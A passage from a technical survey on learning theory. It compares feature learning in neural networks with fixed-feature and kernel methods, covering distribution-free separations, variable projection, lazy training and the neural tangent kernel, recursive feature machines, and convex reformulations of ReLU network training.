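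*The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (Karchmer and Malach, 2025) uses this model to prove a limit on distribution-free training. Suppose a network with S parameters trains for T steps of gradient descent on random batches, and each gradient entry is clipped to [−1, 1] and rounded to a multiple of c. Suppose also that the expected loss (half the squared error) is at most 1/10 for every target in the class and every input distribution. Then, for any way of drawing targets at random from the class, most targets can be approximated well by a weighted sum of random features, and the number of features needed is at most a fixed power of TS/c².

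The proof has four steps:

1. Convert the training run into a statistical-query algorithm. It asks one query per parameter at each step, TS in total, with tolerance c/8.
2. Use a known result to bound the class's statistical-query dimension by about TS/c². This dimension is the largest k for which the class contains k functions that are nearly orthogonal under some distribution, with average products of at most 1/k.
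3. Show that a low dimension makes random guesses slightly useful. If we draw another function from the class and flip its sign where necessary to match the target on one random example, it has a small but not negligible chance of predicting the target a little better than a coin toss.
4. Combine many of these weak predictors by boosting, a standard method that gives more weight to examples on which the earlier predictors made mistakes.

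The theorem limits how the number of features grows, but its bound is too large to be useful for a real network. The proof raises the statistical-query dimension to a power of about 24, so if TS/c² is a million, the bound is of order 10^144.

The theorem requires coarse rounding as well as large batches, because if the gradients are precise enough relative to the batch size, gradient descent can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. It can then learn parities, which random features cannot approximate efficiently.

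### The open problem and the first counterexample

In the summer of 2026, Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026), in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, asked whether distribution-free learning always implies a low dimension complexity. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VALG*, state the two versions of the question in full. Both concern learning with an expected error below 1/4:

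- If stochastic gradient descent on a fully connected ReLU network with S parameters succeeds in T steps, is the dimension complexity at most a constant times TS?
- If a statistical-query algorithm succeeds with q queries of tolerance τ, is the dimension complexity at most a constant times q/τ²?

Patel (2026), in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*, showed in September that the answer to the statistical-query version is no. The counterexample uses n = m³ bits, divided into m blocks of m² bits each. Each block has its own condition, which requires some of its bits to be on and others off. The target is 1 if at least one block meets its condition and −1 otherwise. For example, with m = 2 there are two blocks of four bits, and one possible target is "bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off, or bit 6 is on".

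The lower bound comes from a 2010 result by Razborov and Sherstov. The labels form a table with a row for every target and a column for every input. The dimension complexity is the smallest rank of any table of real numbers with the same signs. Razborov and Sherstov proved that matching the signs of just part of the label table requires a rank of at least 2^Ω(m).

Patel's learning algorithm works on one block at a time. If the labels are roughly balanced, about half the inputs meet at least one condition, so at least one of the m conditions holds on at least 1/(3m) of the inputs. The label is 1 whenever a condition holds, so predicting the label from this condition alone is correct with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(5m), or 52% with ten blocks. An existing algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues can find a rule almost as good as the best single condition, even though the other blocks affect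 the labels. Boosting then raises the accuracy to 99%.

Each block has m² bits, and the algorithm for finding a condition on k bits needs about 2^(k^(1/3)) queries. The total is therefore 2^Õ(m^(2/3)) queries, with tolerance 1/2^Õ(m^(2/3)), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. Since m grows faster than m^(2/3), the dimension complexity eventually exceeds every fixed power of the number of queries and of the inverse tolerance.

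### One gradient step followed by a convex fit

Patel's algorithm is a special-purpose method, not the training of a network. Barzilai showed that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class of targets under every input distribution. Each hidden unit receives the bits of one block together with their opposites, so a block of four bits provides eight inputs such as "bit 3 is on" and "bit 3 is off". Training has two stages:

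1. Start with random weights and draw a batch of labelled examples. Add random noise to each hidden unit's bias, drawn separately for each example, and compute the gradient of the logistic loss. Change each hidden weight and bias by exactly 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, or leave it unchanged if its gradient is zero. Then remove the noise.
2. Fix the hidden weights and biases, and fit only the output weights by stochastic gradient descent on fresh examples, again with the logistic loss. This is a convex problem, and a limit on the size of the output weights keeps the allowed set convex.

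An example affects a unit's gradient only if the unit is active on it. The noise makes different units active on different examples, and it can leave a unit active on just a few. If there are enough units, some will be active only on a few examples that all meet their block's condition.

Suppose the condition is "bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off", and one unit is active on only two examples, in which its block reads 1100 and 1001. Both examples have the label 1. If the unit's output weight is positive, the step adds 1 to the weight of every input that is on in at least one of them. The inputs "bit 1 is off" and "bit 3 is on", which represent the two ways to violate the condition, are the only ones that are off in both examples, so their weights do not change. Apart from the effect of its small random starting weights, the unit now computes a constant minus the number of violations. A new block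 that reads 1101 has no violations, and one that reads 0111 has two.

In larger blocks, a few examples can leave some harmless inputs unseen too, so the count may be too high. The proof handles this by combining many units to approximate a Chebyshev polynomial that is 1 when there are no violations and close to zero when there are between 1 and r. If r is small, a unit must respond to about m²/r well-chosen examples, and such units become exponentially rarer as that number grows. If r is large, the polynomial needs a degree of about √r, and the number of units grows exponentially with the degree. The two requirements balance at r = m^(4/3), where m²/r and √r both equal m^(2/3).

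For any desired error ε below 1/4, the number of parameters times the number of examples is at most

exp(O(m^(2/3)·log²(m/ε))),

where O hides a constant factor. The dimension complexity is still at least 2^Ω(m).

### Why the two theorems are compatible

Karchmer and Malach proved that distribution-free training implies a random-feature approximation whose size is a power of the training cost. Barzilai proved that some classes need more fixed features than any power of the training cost. The theorems do not contradict each other because they ask different things of the features:

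| | Karchmer and Malach | Barzilai |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | at most a power of the training cost | more than any power of the training cost |
| Targets they must handle | most targets drawn from a chosen distribution | every target in the class |
| Accuracy they must reach | a small average error | the correct sign at every input |
| Choice of features | random | any fixed list |

These requirements can differ enormously. Karchmer and Malach describe a class of functions on n bits whose dimension complexity is 2^Ω(n^(1/4)). For most functions in the class, a number of random features proportional to 1/ε is enough to reach an average error of ε, regardless of n.

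Their result also applies to the class that Patel and Barzilai studied. Patel's algorithm shows that this class has statistical-query dimension at most 2^Õ(m^(2/3)). Raising this to the 24th power multiplies the exponent by 24, which the Õ absorbs, so 2^Õ(m^(2/3)) random features are enough for a small average error on most targets. Barzilai's theorem rules out representing every target exactly with a fixed basis of this size, but it doesn't rule out approximating most of them well, which is often all a user needs.

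### How far the distribution-free advantage reaches

The gap is superpolynomial but not exponential. In Barzilai's result, for any large enough time budget R, there is a class that the network learns within time R but whose dimension complexity is at least R^Ω((log R)^(1/3)). The exponent grows very slowly with R. Training time also grows quickly with the number of bits n, roughly like exp(n^(2/9)).

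The proven advantage appears only for very large problems. If we set the unspecified constants in both bounds to 1 and the desired error to 0.1, the bound on training resources falls below the bound on features only when m exceeds about 300 million. The constants in the proof are much larger, so the actual crossover in these bounds requires an even larger m. The theorem therefore establishes that the advantage exists, but not that it matters at a practical scale.

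The network also has the correct blocks built into its connections, so training does not have to discover them. The comparison is still fair to fixed features, because the lower bound also covers features designed with full knowledge of the blocks. But the built-in blocks and the added noise make the network less like an ordinary fully connected one. Barzilai regards the question that Feldman and colleagues asked as settled for natural gradient-based training, but leaves open whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent without added noise can achieve a similar separation. Zhang and colleagues state Feldman and colleagues' question for a fully connected network trained with plain gradient steps, which the theorem does not cover.

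In one restricted case, trained features provably give no such advantage. VALG, an AI system that Zhang and colleagues built for research in learning theory, studied two-layer ReLU networks with no biases, on targets whose label flips when every input changes sign. Because σ(t) − σ(−t) = t for a ReLU σ, f(x) − f(−x) is a linear function of x for any such network f. If the network classifies both x and −x correctly, this function has the same sign as the label of x. So if the network is correct everywhere, this linear function gives a rule that is also correct everywhere. VALG proved that a correct linear rule also exists if training reaches a small enough expected error on every input distribution. With 100 input bits, an expected error below 1/202 is enough, and the original 100 inputs then serve as a fixed basis for the whole class.

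## How much of the convex problem survives when a network is trained?

If a network's hidden weights are fixed and the loss is a convex function of the output, fitting the output weights is a convex problem. A training method can use this fact by solving the convex problem again after every change to the hidden weights, by keeping the hidden weights so close to their starting values that the features hardly change, or by learning the features first and then fitting only the output weights. Barzilai's two-stage algorithm took the last approach.

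### Solving for the output weights at every step

Golub and Pereyra published a method called variable projection in 1973. According to *Boost Like a (Var)Pro* (2026), they designed it for least-squares problems in which some parameters enter linearly and others do not, and researchers have since used it to train networks.

For example, we can fit the curve f(x) = c·(1 − e^(−wx)), which rises and then levels off, to the three Edinburgh data points. The curve has one hidden weight, w, and one output weight, c.

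1. Choose a starting value for the hidden weight, say w = 1. The feature's values at the three inputs are then 0.55, 0.85 and 0.95.
2. Solve for the best output weight by least squares. This gives c = 2.75 and a loss of 0.248.
3. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to w, with c held at 2.75, and move w a small step downhill.
4. Solve for c again and repeat.

The method ends near w = 0.44 and c = 3.93, with a loss of 0.010.

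Step 2 makes c a function of w, and substituting this function into the loss gives a reduced loss that depends on w alone. The reduced loss is the squared distance from the measured outputs to the flat sheet of outputs that the current features can produce. Step 3 can ignore the effect of w on the best c when it computes the slope of the reduced loss. The loss has zero slope with respect to c at the best c, so a small change in c does not affect the loss to first order.

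Solving for c also makes the search better conditioned. At the minimum of the full loss over c and w, the condition number is about 700, because raising c and lowering w nearly cancel. Gradient descent on both weights, even with the best fixed step size, can need more than 2,000 steps to reduce the distance to the minimum a thousandfold. *Local Geometry of Least Squares for Unmixing Signals with Parameter-Dependent Dictionaries* (2026) explains that variable projection has this advantage in general because it removes directions in which the linear weights change without lowering the loss.

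### Why the reduced problem is still non-convex

In the example, the curve becomes a constant as w grows, and the reduced loss rises towards 1.68 and levels off. A convex function that has started to rise cannot level off, so the reduced loss is not convex. The reduced loss also jumps at w = 0, where the feature is zero everywhere. The loss is 14.91 there but only 0.28 for values of w close to zero.

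The earlier argument about swapping units also applies to the reduced loss when there are several hidden units. In the |x| example, averaging the two orderings sets both hidden weights to zero, and then no choice of output weights can fit |x|. As shown earlier, a search for a sine wave's frequency can also get stuck even when each step uses the best amplitude.

Dus (2026), in *Grassmannian Geometry and Global Convergence of Variable Projection for Neural Networks*, identifies a case with no spurious minima. Suppose training can choose any p-dimensional sheet through the origin, where p is the number of features, and not just the sheets that some hidden weights produce. The gradient is then zero only when the sheet contains the measured outputs, so the fit is perfect, or when it is perpendicular to them. A perpendicular sheet is not a minimum, because tilting it slightly towards the outputs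 lowers the loss.

Dus extends this result to networks with at least n − p hidden weights, where n is the number of data points and p is the number of features. With 1,000 data points and 100 features, the network needs at least 900. The proof requires that small changes in the hidden weights can move the network's output in every direction outside the current sheet, which is a slightly stronger condition than Dus assumes. Dus treats separately the points where features become linearly dependent, such as w = 0 in the example.

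### The same idea for classification

Classifiers usually minimise log loss, which has no formula for the best output weights but is still convex in them, so Newton's method with a check on the step length can find the minimum. Patel, Trask and colleagues (2020), in *A block coordinate descent optimizer for classification problems exploiting convexity*, alternated a few Newton steps on the output weights with one Adam step on the hidden weights. The Newton steps take little compute if the last hidden layer is small. In their fully connected network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, that layer had 10 units, so there were about 100 output weights.

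On CIFAR-10, the method reached ordinary training's best validation accuracy in about a quarter as many iterations. It also raised the final test accuracy of a convolutional network by 1.76%, but with fully connected networks the two methods ended at similar accuracies. Each iteration takes more computation than an ordinary one, and Patel and colleagues did not compare running times.

On a simpler task, in which a network sorts points in a square into five classes, ordinary training produced features with sharp jumps at the class boundaries, while the alternating method produced smoother ones. In the illustrated run, validation accuracy was 98.0% with the alternating method and 96.2% with ordinary training. But solving for the output weights too precisely caused overfitting, so a better solution of the convex part does not always give a better classifier.

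### Output weights that learn faster

Ordinary training can imitate variable projection by giving the output weights a much higher learning rate than the hidden weights. As the ratio of the two rates grows, the output weights stay closer to the best values for the current hidden weights. Researchers call this two-timescale training.

Several proofs show that training can recover the right features when another network has generated the targets. *Leveraging the two timescale regime to demonstrate convergence of neural networks* (2023) shows that when the target is a function of one input with jumps, exactly one hidden unit moves to each jump. In *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks*, Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2025) prove that, for infinitely wide networks with a ridge penalty on the output weights, the distribution of hidden weights converges to that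 of the network that generated the targets. The error shrinks exponentially in the limit of no penalty and more slowly with a positive penalty.

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study fine-tuning a network to fit a sum of m + 1 ReLUs of d inputs, with orthonormal hidden weights. Pretraining has already found m of the ReLUs, and one spare unit has a very small hidden weight vector in a random direction. They prove that two-timescale training turns the spare unit towards the missing direction and leaves the other units almost unchanged.

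The spare unit moves first because its weight vector is short. A short weight vector needs a large output weight to have any effect, and the large output weight amplifies the gradient for the hidden weights. A unit's turning speed is inversely proportional to its squared length, so a unit of length 0.01 turns 10,000 times as fast as a unit of length 1.

The number of examples needed is proportional to d and does not depend on m. Learning all m + 1 directions from scratch would take at least on the order of m·d examples, because there are that many unknown numbers.

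The reduced loss in this problem has spurious local minima, even with unlimited data, so training still needs a good starting point when the output weights are recomputed exactly. The theorem therefore requires d to be at least a constant times m², which makes a random starting direction very likely to lie outside the basins of these minima.

### Lazy training

If the hidden weights barely move, the features barely change, and training behaves almost like a fixed-basis fit. To see when this happens, take a model with a single weight,

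f = α(w² − 1),

and one data point with target 1. Training starts at w = 1, where the output is zero. Near this point the curve is close to its tangent, 2α(w − 1), which is linear in w.

| Scale α | Final w | Final w for the tangent model | Change in the slope of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 | 1.5 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.049 | 1.05 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1.005 | 1.005 | 0.5% |

When α is large, a tiny change in w is enough to reach the target, and the slope hardly changes on the way. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, show that almost any differentiable model behaves like this if its output starts near zero and they multiply it by a large enough constant. They measure the effect with the ratio

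κ = (initial error) × (second derivative) / (first derivative)²,

where the derivatives are those of the output with respect to the weights. Training is lazy when κ is much smaller than 1. In the example κ = 1/(2α), which is 0.5 in the first row and 0.005 in the last.

A very wide network can be lazy without anyone choosing a large scale. Suppose a network sums m hidden units and divides by √m. If every weight moves by about 1/√m in a helpful direction, the combined change in the output does not shrink as m grows. With a million units, each weight needs to move only about 0.001. Chizat and colleagues prove that, with suitable random starting weights, κ shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √m. If the network divides by m instead, their bound on κ does not shrink, and the features can move even at infinite width.

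### The neural tangent kernel

For a network with many weights, the tangent model is

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + g1(x)·Δ1 + ... + gP(x)·ΔP.

Here f₀ is the network's output before training, Δk is the change in the k-th weight, and gk(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight at the start of training. The tangent model is a basis expansion with the derivatives g1, ..., gP as fixed features and the weight changes as coefficients, so fitting it by least squares is convex. For a two-layer network with output a1·σ(w1·x) + ... + am·σ(wm·x), the features are the hidden units σ(wj·x) and the functions aj·σ′(wj·x)·xi, one for each hidden weight.

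The inner product of the feature lists for two inputs is the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = g1(x)g1(x′) + ... + gP(x)gP(x′).

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel of that name. According to Chizat and colleagues, the paper showed that a network with standard random starting weights behaves like its tangent model when all its layers become infinitely wide.

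The kernel also explains why lazy training reaches a global minimum. Let r be the list of the network's errors at the n data points, J the table of derivatives with one row per data point and one column per weight, and ½‖r‖² the loss. Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rate −Jᵀr, so the errors change at the rate

dr/dt = −JJᵀr.

The n × n table JJᵀ contains the kernel's values for all pairs of data points. If all its eigenvalues are positive, every list of errors shrinks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, for any errors on the training set, some change in the weights can then correct them.

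Small weight changes cannot correct every error when the network has too few independent features, which here are the derivatives of its output with respect to its weights. For example, a single active ReLU unit a·σ(w·x) with one input has the derivatives w·x with respect to a and a·x with respect to w. Both are multiples of x, so small changes in the weights can correct only errors proportional to x.

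In an ordinary network, J changes during training, and an eigenvalue of JJᵀ can reach zero before the errors do. In lazy training J is almost constant, so eigenvalues that start positive stay positive. Chizat and colleagues prove exponential convergence to a global minimum for squared error and similar losses, given three conditions:

- The derivatives at the data points are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as data points.
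- The output starts close to zero.
- The scale is large enough.

When the network has fewer weights than data points, the proof guarantees only that training converges to a local minimum, and hidden weights further from their initial values may give a lower loss.

### What lazy training gives up

The tangent features depend on the random starting weights but not on the labels, so the earlier lower bounds for fixed features, such as those for sparse parities, apply to them.

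Chizat and colleagues measured the difference on CIFAR-10 using two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and a ResNet, which they made seven or eight times wider than usual. For lazy training, they multiplied each network's output by 10 million. The table also includes published results for two methods with fixed features.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
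| VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Random features | not given | 84.2% |
| Hand-designed features | not given | 82.3% |
| VGG-11, lazy training | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, lazy training | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The features were only partly to blame for the lazy networks' poor results, because these networks did badly even on the training images, which they had enough weights to fit. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, which made the convex problem too slow to solve. They cite another tangent model whose architecture avoids this difficulty and which reached 77.4% accuracy. That is probably a fairer estimate of what tangent features could do at the time, but it is still about 12 percentage points below the ordinary VGG-11.

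Conditioning mattered less in a smaller experiment. Chizat and colleagues trained a network with 50 units on 1,000 examples, using targets from a network with three hidden units and 100 inputs. As they made training lazier by increasing the size of the starting weights, the test error rose until it matched that of the tangent model. In a two-dimensional version, networks with large and small starting weights both fitted the data almost perfectly, but only the one with small starting weights recovered the directions of the target network's three hidden units.

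*Kernel Reboot* (2026) similarly attributes the poor results of infinite-width tangent kernels to their fixed features. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) found that the last hidden layer of very wide but finite ReLU networks moved far from its starting values, so a wide network need not behave like its infinite-width limit. The paper also argues that the tangent kernel remains a useful baseline because it often predicts well on new data.

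### Linear heads on frozen features

Many practitioners take a network already trained on a large data set, freeze its hidden weights, and fit only a new output layer, called a linear head, for their own task. This procedure, called linear probing, is a convex problem with squared or logistic loss, and the learned features serve as the fixed basis.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review, describes linear probing as the simplest and least resource-intensive way to reuse a network. According to the review, specialised tasks such as outlining small tumours often require fine-tuning, which trains the hidden weights as well.

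*Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) compares linear heads with fine-tuned models on recognising infrastructure in satellite data. The linear heads had low scores, but cutting the labelled training set to 30% of its size lowered those scores by only 5% to 18%, compared with 27% for fine-tuned models. One would expect this if a linear head has fewer parameters to estimate but also less to gain from extra data.

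The benefit of fine-tuning also depends on the network's settings. *Now We Know?* (2026) tests two pretrained satellite-image models that divide each image into square patches. With the smallest patches, fine-tuning raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 0.642 to 0.873. With coarse patches, it sometimes gave worse results than frozen features. Training on the frozen features was not a convex problem, because the new output stage had several layers.

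Boursier and Flammarion's toy experiment shows how fine-tuning can do damage. They gave a network 20 of the 21 features it needed, with 500 inputs and 4,000 examples. Only 500 of the 10,500 hidden weights belonged to the missing feature.

- A linear head could not reduce the test error below a certain level, because it could not create the missing feature.
- Fine-tuning all the weights at the same rate fitted the training data almost perfectly, but it overfitted and damaged the 20 good features.
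- Fitting a linear head first and then fine-tuning worked well at the beginning, but it eventually damaged the features about as much.
- Two-timescale training kept the good features almost intact and gave much lower test errors, although it took more passes through the data.

A penalty on moving the hidden weights away from their pretrained values worked about as well as two-timescale training. The penalty suits this task particularly well because the pretrained features are already exactly right. Boursier and Flammarion note that it could hinder learning if those features needed small corrections.

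### Recursive feature machines

A kernel method can also adapt its features to the data. Recursive feature machines, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, alternate between fitting a kernel and changing how the kernel measures distance:

1. Start with an ordinary kernel, which treats all directions in the input space alike.
2. Fit the coefficients by kernel ridge regression. This is a convex problem.
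3. Compute the gradient ∇f of the fitted function at each data point and average the tables ∇f∇fᵀ. Call the result M.
4. Replace the squared distance ‖x − x′‖² in the kernel with (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′), and return to step 2.

Suppose the fitted function is 3x1 + x2 and there are 98 other inputs. Its gradient is 3 in the first input, 1 in the second and 0 in the rest. The new squared distance between two points is therefore the square of the difference in 3x1 + x2. Two points with the same value of 3x1 + x2 now count as identical, however much their other inputs differ. Each fit is convex, but the whole procedure is not a single convex problem, because each kernel depends on the previous fit.

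This works well if the same few directions matter everywhere, but less well if the directions that matter vary by region. Suppose the data form two equally large clusters, and the target equals x1 in one and x2 in the other. Then M gives x1 and x2 equal weight in both clusters, although only one of them matters in each.

### Why a network can do better on clustered data

A single hidden unit can be active in one cluster and inactive elsewhere. Suppose an input r is 1 in the cluster and 0 elsewhere. Then the unit σ(x2 + 10r − 10) equals σ(x2) inside the cluster and is zero outside it unless x2 exceeds 10.

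In *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested whether training produces units like this. They generated data with 1, 2, 10 or 50 clusters and 40 inputs. In each cluster, the target was a nonlinear function of one direction, plus a little noise. They compared two-layer networks of 4,096 units with recursive feature machines and with an ordinary kernel, using 20,000 to 500,000 examples.

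With one or two clusters, the recursive feature machine was about as accurate as the network, and both were much more accurate than the ordinary kernel. As the number of clusters grew, the recursive feature machine lost most of its advantage over the ordinary kernel, while the network remained better than both. Abedsoltan and colleagues also used the true cluster labels to fit separate models to each cluster. With enough data, the single network beat the separate ordinary kernels, but separate recursive feature machines were slightly better than the network.

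The hidden weights show how the network did this. With 50 clusters, about 22% of the active ReLU units had weights that pointed almost entirely along one cluster's centre and its relevant direction. Randomly reoriented weights almost never did. Of these specialised units, 99.5% got more than half of their total squared activation from their own cluster.

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, distinguish this kind of specialisation from a weaker form of feature learning, in which a layer responds more strongly to a useful feature but no particular units specialise in it. Changing one distance measure for the whole data set is closer to the weaker form.

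Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove a gap between networks and recursive feature machines on data with K clusters. Each cluster has its own relevant direction, perpendicular to the others, and the target applies the same bounded function in every cluster. As K grows, the best-fitting network under a limit on the size of its weights reaches an error that tends to zero, using a number of examples that grows only like a power of K. A recursive feature machine cannot do this if its number of examples grows like any fixed power of K, even if it is given the exact M for the true function.

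The proof for the recursive feature machine again relies on counting dimensions. M gives all K directions equal weight, so the kernel does not distinguish between them. The part of the target that behaves like a polynomial of degree q lies in a space whose dimension grows like K^q, and a kernel fit to n examples combines only n functions. A bounded function that isn't constant has parts of arbitrarily high degree. If n grows like K³, for example, the fit misses almost all of the parts of degree four and above.

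The theorem assumes that we already have the best network weights, but finding them is a non-convex problem. The number of examples it proves sufficient grows like K⁷, where K is the number of clusters. For 50 clusters, that is about 780 billion examples if the constant is 1, far more than the experiments used. A separate theorem shows that hidden units with small random starting weights specialise early in training, but it does not show that training goes on to reach a low error.

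The specialised units are also useful outside the network. In another experiment, Abedsoltan and colleagues trained a ReLU network without cluster labels, froze it, and grouped the inputs by which hidden units responded to them. They fitted a separate recursive feature machine to each group. This worked better than fitting one recursive feature machine to all the data, and nearly as well as using the true clusters.

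## Can features be learned by solving a convex problem?

Features can be learned by solving a convex problem if we list every possible feature in advance and use a sparsity penalty to select a few. Only the coefficients are then unknown, so the problem is convex for any convex loss. But the list is usually infinite or extremely long, and searching it can be as hard as training a network.

Gradient descent found a sine wave's frequency on the window from −5 to 5 only if it started near the target. We can instead use a lasso penalty to fit the coefficients of 50 sines with fixed frequencies 0.63, 1.26, ..., 31.4. These sines are orthogonal on the window, so if the target is sin(10.05x), the sixteenth sine gets a nonzero coefficient and the other 49 get exactly zero, which identifies the frequency without a starting guess.

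However, the target's frequency may not be on the list, and the fit then needs many sines to approximate the target. A finer list reduces this problem, but its neighbouring features are nearly identical.

### An infinite list of features

In 2005 Bengio and colleagues proposed listing every possible hidden unit, an approach they called convex neural networks. Bach later analysed it in detail. There is one unit φᵥ for each setting v of the hidden weights, so the list is infinite and the coefficients become a signed measure μ. A signed measure assigns a positive or negative amount to each region of possible hidden weights, much as a charge distribution assigns electric charge to each part of a room. The output is

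f(x) = ∫ φᵥ(x) dμ(v).

The penalty is the measure's total variation, its total mass with signs ignored. If the measure is concentrated on finitely many units, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of their coefficients, as in the lasso. The output is linear in μ and the penalty is convex, so training is a convex problem.

Although the list is infinite, some best fit uses at most n units, where n is the number of data points. Suppose a best fit uses more than n. Each unit's outputs at the data points form a list of n numbers, so these lists must be linearly dependent, and we can change the coefficients in some direction without changing the predictions at those points. The penalty changes at a constant rate along this direction until a coefficient reaches zero. That rate must be zero, because otherwise moving one way or the other would lower the penalty. We can therefore move until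 one unit disappears, and repeat until at most n remain.

### Searching for the next unit

The proof doesn't identify the n units. A common approach is to add them one at a time. Suppose the objective is half the squared error plus β times the total variation, and r is the current list of errors. Adding a unit φ with a small coefficient ε changes the objective by about

−ε·(r·φ) + β|ε|,

where r·φ is the inner product of the errors with the unit's outputs. The new unit helps only if this inner product is larger than β in absolute value. Because the problem is convex, we have reached the global minimum once the current coefficients are optimal and no missing unit passes this test.

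1. Compute the current errors.
2. Find the unit whose outputs have the largest inner product with them, in absolute value.
3. Add this unit and refit all the coefficients, which is a convex problem.
4. Repeat until no missing unit passes the test.

These methods work well if step 2 is easy. Bach shows that if we cap the total variation instead of penalising it, the excess loss after t steps is at most a constant divided by t. In *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning*, an overview of convex approaches to training, Zeger and Pilanci (2026) report that with hinge loss the method of Bengio and colleagues reaches the global minimum in at most n + 1 steps.

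Step 2 is a non-convex problem. For threshold units, it amounts to finding the linear classifier with the lowest weighted error. Bach notes that it is NP-hard even to distinguish data sets where some linear classifier gets almost every point right from those where none does much better than guessing.

An approximate search in step 2 would be good enough, but guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best score is also NP-hard for both threshold and ReLU units. If step 2 could guarantee half the best score, for example, a modified version of the method would do at least as well as the best model with half the allowed total variation.

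### Training as a change in the distribution of units

The mean-field view is another way to make the problem convex. It writes a two-layer network as an average over its units,

f(x) = (1/m)·(a1·σ(w1·x) + ... + am·σ(wm·x)),

and treats the distribution of the pairs (w, a) as the unknown. The output is linear in this distribution, so a convex loss is also convex in it.

Reordering the units no longer causes a problem, because every ordering gives the same distribution. Averaging two networks' weights can destroy the features of both, but the midpoint of their distributions takes half its units from each network. Its output is the average of their outputs, and because the loss is convex in the output, its loss is at most the average of their losses.

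Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which moves each unit through the space of weights rather than along such mixtures, and the loss is not convex in the units' positions. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, prove that it still converges to a global minimum under idealised conditions. The number of units must tend to infinity, the steps must be infinitesimally small, and the units must start in a suitable arrangement.

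The starting arrangement matters because gradient descent can only move the units it has. In our earlier example with data points at 1 and −1, training failed if all the starting weights had the same sign. Starting with units spread over all directions avoids this failure.

*A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) also describes a network by the distribution of its units. Zeger and Pilanci list the speed of convergence and the number of units required as open questions for Chizat and Bach's approach. The theorem therefore helps explain why wide networks often train well, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular network will.

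### Weight decay as a sparsity penalty

Training a two-layer ReLU network with weight decay, the usual penalty on the squares of all the weights, has an exact convex formulation with finitely many unknowns.

Take the loss (aw − 1)² + 0.5(a² + w²) from earlier, which is not convex. The model's output depends only on the product c = aw. Among all pairs with a given product, the penalty is smallest when a and w have equal size, and it then equals |c|. The problem becomes

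minimise (c − 1)² + |c|,

which is convex and has its minimum at c = 0.5.

The same works for a ReLU unit a·σ(w·x). If we double the hidden weights and halve the output weight, the output stays the same. The scaling that minimises the penalty ½(‖w‖² + a²) reduces it to ‖w‖·|a|. For example, a hidden weight of 4 and an output weight of 1 give a penalty of 8.5, while weights of 2 and 2 give the same function with a penalty of 4. Weight decay therefore penalises each unit's size ‖w‖·|a|, not the square of that size, which tends to remove units altogether.

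### ReLU units with one input

With a single input variable and a penalty on the weights but not the shifts, we can replace the infinite list of ReLUs with a short one. At the three Edinburgh inputs 0.8, 1.9 and 3.1, the unit σ(x − 1.35) has outputs 0, 0.55 and 1.75. These are the averages of the outputs of σ(x − 0.8) and σ(x − 1.9), so half of each can replace it with the same penalty. In general, we only need bends at the data points.

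Zeger and Pilanci describe the result as an ordinary lasso with at most 2n features, σ(x − xj) and σ(xj − x). A constant is also free, since a unit with a tiny weight and a huge shift produces one at almost no cost. For a penalty close to zero, one best fit to the Edinburgh data is

f(x) = 1.75 + 0.5·σ(x − 0.8) − 0.59·σ(1.9 − x).

Its objective value is 1.09, compared with 1.68 for the exact two-unit fit from the section on hardness. The straight line that trapped the network there is not a local minimum of this problem, because the problem is convex. The best fit is not unique. Replacing 0.5·σ(x − 0.8) with 1.15 − 0.5·σ(3.1 − x) leaves the fit to the data and the objective value unchanged, but lowers the prediction at x = 4 from 3.35 to 2.90.

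### The exact problem for several inputs

In *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, Pilanci and Ergen (2020) used convex duality to derive the finite problem for any number of inputs. Merging units gives the same problem.

A unit's activation pattern is the set of data points at which it is active. Let X be the table of inputs, with one row per data point, and let Dᵢ be the table that has ones on its diagonal for the points in pattern i and zeros elsewhere. A unit with hidden weights u and this pattern has outputs DᵢXu, which are linear in u. It has the pattern as long as

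(2Dᵢ − I)Xu ≥ 0,

which means that u·x is at least zero at the active points and at most zero at the others. The vectors u that satisfy these inequalities form a convex cone.

Now take two units with the same pattern and positive output weights. We first move each output weight into the hidden weights, which gives vectors v and v′ with cost ‖v‖ + ‖v′‖. A single unit with the vector v + v′ has the same pattern and the same total output, and by the triangle inequality it costs no more. The same argument applies to negative units. A best network therefore needs at most one positive and one negative unit per pattern, so training becomes

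minimise ½‖Σ DᵢX(vᵢ − wᵢ) − y‖² + β·Σ(‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖),

where vᵢ belongs to the positive unit for pattern i and wᵢ to the negative one, and each must lie in the cone for its pattern.

This is a group lasso with extra linear constraints. A group lasso penalizes the length of each group of coefficients, so it sets entire groups to zero instead of single coefficients. Here each group holds the coefficients of one possible hidden unit.

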